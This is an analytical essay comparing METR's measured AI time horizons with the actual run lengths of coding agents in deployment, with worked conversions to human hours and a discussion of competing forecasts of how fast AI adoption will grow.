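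The update also included research tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A work-week horizon therefore applies to work with a checkable answer, and a developer who delegates a vaguely defined week of work can expect a worse result.

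Nguyen and Fithian had raised a different problem a month earlier. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they dropped that assumption and fitted the curve's shape to the data, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. However, they point out that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which is where the November estimates lie.

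### Converting run lengths into human hours

The 99.9th percentile in SWE-chat was 55 minutes. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12 hours by this gives a ratio of about 13, while the same method gives seven for Anthropic's data. With a 40-hour work week as the numerator, the SWE-chat ratio is 44. The ratio can grow like this without anyone changing their behaviour, because using a newer model's figure in the numerator is enough to raise it.

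According to METR, a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they write code in one go and look up less. METR doesn't publish an exact speed-up because it depends on the provider and the setup, so the factors below are assumptions.

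| Agent's run time | 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 10 times faster |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 45 seconds (Anthropic, median) | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 42 minutes (Anthropic, 99.9th percentile) | 1.4 hours | 2.8 hours | 7 hours |
| 55 minutes (SWE-chat, 99.9th percentile) | 1.8 hours | 3.7 hours | 9.2 hours |

If agents work four times as fast as people, the gap between 42 minutes and five hours shrinks from a factor of seven to less than two. If they work ten times as fast, the 42-minute run contains more work than the five-hour task. The median run is equivalent to a few minutes of human work at any of these speeds, so the conversion affects conclusions about the longest runs much more than those about ordinary ones.

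The right factor for long runs is probably not the highest one, because much of a long run can be waiting. A test suite takes just as long when a person starts it. Suppose a 42-minute run contains 25 minutes of tests and 17 minutes in which the agent works ten times as fast as a person:

25 + 17 × 10 = 195 minutes

The run then represents about 3.3 hours of human work, an overall speed-up of 4.6 times. If the agent spent some of the 42 minutes waiting for a response to a permission prompt, the speed-up is even lower.

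METR's task lengths also depend on who was timed. Its testers are skilled but new to the code, and METR thinks their times are probably too long for someone who knows the project. A developer familiar with the code might finish one of its five-hour tasks in much less time. Anyone estimating the human time for a real request has to choose between assuming a newcomer and assuming someone who knows the project, and make the same assumption on both sides of the comparison.

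Even in matching units, a percentile of run length and a horizon measure different things. An agent that could complete a year of work alone would still have a median run of under a minute if most requests were to rename a variable. A long run may also have failed, or covered only part of a task that continued after the next message.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison starts from the tasks people delegate. An analyst would sample requests from usage logs and ask experts how long each would take a person, without telling them how long the agent took. The analyst would also record whether the agent succeeded and how much help it needed. The analyst could then compare the lengths of the tasks people delegate with the lengths of the tasks the agent completes reliably. Measuring an overhang would also require a sample of the work people kept for themselves, which usage logs don't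 record.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, comes closest to making this comparison. It covers OpenAI's own researchers and estimates that agents succeed without human help at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks overall, though the rate varies widely between kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

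Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when the comparison uses the best models of September, whose horizon Naam estimates at 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

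These ratios depend heavily on how Naam estimated the METR figures. Naam extrapolated them from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour in February. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to about four hours by September, some 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses, and some from researchers who know their projects and would need less time than METR's testers. A 20-fold gap is still too large to dismiss, and it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

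OpenAI's two figures also fit METR's formula surprisingly well. A success rate of 46% at around 2.8 hours (the geometric middle of the range) and 80% at 12 minutes implies a slope of 0.4, as in the earlier example, and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. If agents work four times as fast as people, Anthropic's 42-minute runs contain 2.8 hours of human work. On this evidence, the longest run in every thousand may already be as long as agents can complete half the time in real work, which would leave no overhang for those runs. This is only a rough check, because the two companies' figures cover different models and months. But it suggests that the size of the overhang depends at least as much on which tasks are used to measure capability as on how people use agents.

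### Why most runs stay short

The gap is clearest for the median run, and the simplest explanation is that most requests are small. A developer who wants a commit message or an explanation of an error doesn't need five hours of work. If the median run does work that would take a person about three minutes, the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found implies that, on tasks like METR's, the agent would be almost as reliable on requests ten times as long. So reliability can't be the main reason for a 45-second median. People either have few larger tasks ready or prefer to give the work out in pieces.

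Reliability matters more for requests of several hours, but a 50% chance of failure isn't automatically too high. If a failed attempt does no harm and is easy to spot, a person can throw it away. Suppose a task takes a person five hours, and writing the request and checking the result take one hour. The agent succeeds half the time, and after a failure the person does the task by hand:

1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours

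Delegating saves an average of an hour and a half. It is worthwhile unless making the request and checking the result take more than two and a half hours in total, or a failure can go undetected and cause damage.

The cost of checking is therefore probably a better explanation than the success rate alone. It can also make short runs the sensible choice for someone who fully trusts the agent. With a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.4, the agent would succeed at about 79% of half-hour tasks. If the person can split the five-hour task into ten such pieces and check each one, the expected time spent redoing failures falls from 2.5 hours to about one:

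10 × 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 1.05 hours

Splitting the task then saves time as long as each of the nine extra checks takes less than about ten minutes. Someone who splits the task for this reason would look as cautious in a log as someone who distrusted the agent.

The example assumes that a piece of a long task is as easy as a separate half-hour task. But METR chooses tasks that can't be trivially split, and a mistake in an early piece can ruin the later ones. The published time-horizon curves can't be used to check the assumption. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's runs, shows that such a curve does not reveal how the risk of failure builds up during a task. Two agents with the same curve could fail at different points, one in the first few minutes and the other near the end. Someone deciding when to check on an agent needs to know when it is likely to fail, and finding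 out requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

Checking also takes longer when passing an automated test isn't enough. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A manager has to read such work closely and repair it, so a long run may save less time than its length suggests.

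Product defaults could also have kept runs short, by stopping agents for approval or encouraging them to ask questions. If defaults had been the main constraint, runs should have lengthened noticeably after the default changed in August, and the SWE-chat data give weak evidence that they didn't. Defaults probably explain some of the stops within runs, but little of the size of the requests.

That leaves less for deployment overhang, in Anthropic's sense, to explain. Anthropic's best evidence for it is that its own staff got better results in late 2025 while intervening less. This shows that a group of expert users could give the agent more freedom without worse results, but not that other users could. Part of the improvement also came from better models, which increase both how much autonomy agents can handle and how much people give them. The word "overhang" also suggests that people would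 benefit from using the spare autonomy, but a person who keeps runs short because checking takes a lot of work would gain nothing from longer ones.

### Two predictions for run length

Nguyen and Fithian place two well-known texts from April 2025 at opposite ends of the debate over how fast AI is advancing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread the way electricity and computers did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they say can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

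Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies a gap between time horizons and run lengths. A company that wants to leave agents alone for a day first needs good automated tests, a way to undo mistakes and someone responsible for the result, and a better model provides none of these. If they are right, run lengths will grow slowly, mostly in organisations that have done this work, and the gap will widen as long as horizons keep doubling every few months. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

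People who expect rapid progress tend to see the lag as temporary, because once an agent can reliably do a day's work, anyone who checks it every few minutes will fall behind those who don't, and the agents can help write the missing tests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from a METR investigation that AI is already dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, but does not discuss run lengths. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI wrote that its agents can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If delegation catches up quickly, the longest runs should lengthen about as fast as horizons, after a short delay, and the increase should then spread to ordinary runs.

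The longest runs kept pace with the length of task agents can complete for a few months, then fell behind. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile grew by about 80%, to 45 minutes, between late September 2025 and early January 2026, which is roughly what a doubling time of 3.6 months would produce. Another eight months at that pace would have brought it to about three and a half hours. Instead, it had slipped to 42 minutes by February, and SWE-chat's figure showed no clear trend up to September.

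This supports the normal-technology view, with the reservation that run length is measured in agent time. If newer models work faster, the same 55 minutes can cover more human work. An agent that went from four to eight times human speed would do twice as much work in a run of the same length. But for the work per run in SWE-chat to have grown as fast as the horizon, agents' speed relative to humans would have had to increase nearly fivefold in eight months. That seems unlikely, because agents spend so much of a long run waiting for tools.

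Total agent time, by contrast, has grown faster than the horizon, at least among the heaviest Codex users on OpenAI's staff. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about half in the two months from early April to June 2026. Over that period, these users' daily agent hours grew by more than that, and those of the heaviest personal users grew by roughly the same amount. Some OpenAI researchers now use up to $23,000 of computing power a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. The growth in hours may have come from running more agents at once, which doesn't change run length.

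Among business users, the hours grew at about half the pace of the horizon, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since businesses have approval processes and customers to protect. If delegation is going to catch up with the horizon, it should do so first among OpenAI's staff, who know the models best and build their own tools. Two months of data can't show whether other companies will follow. Even at OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and the November tests suggest that agents are worst at this part of the work.
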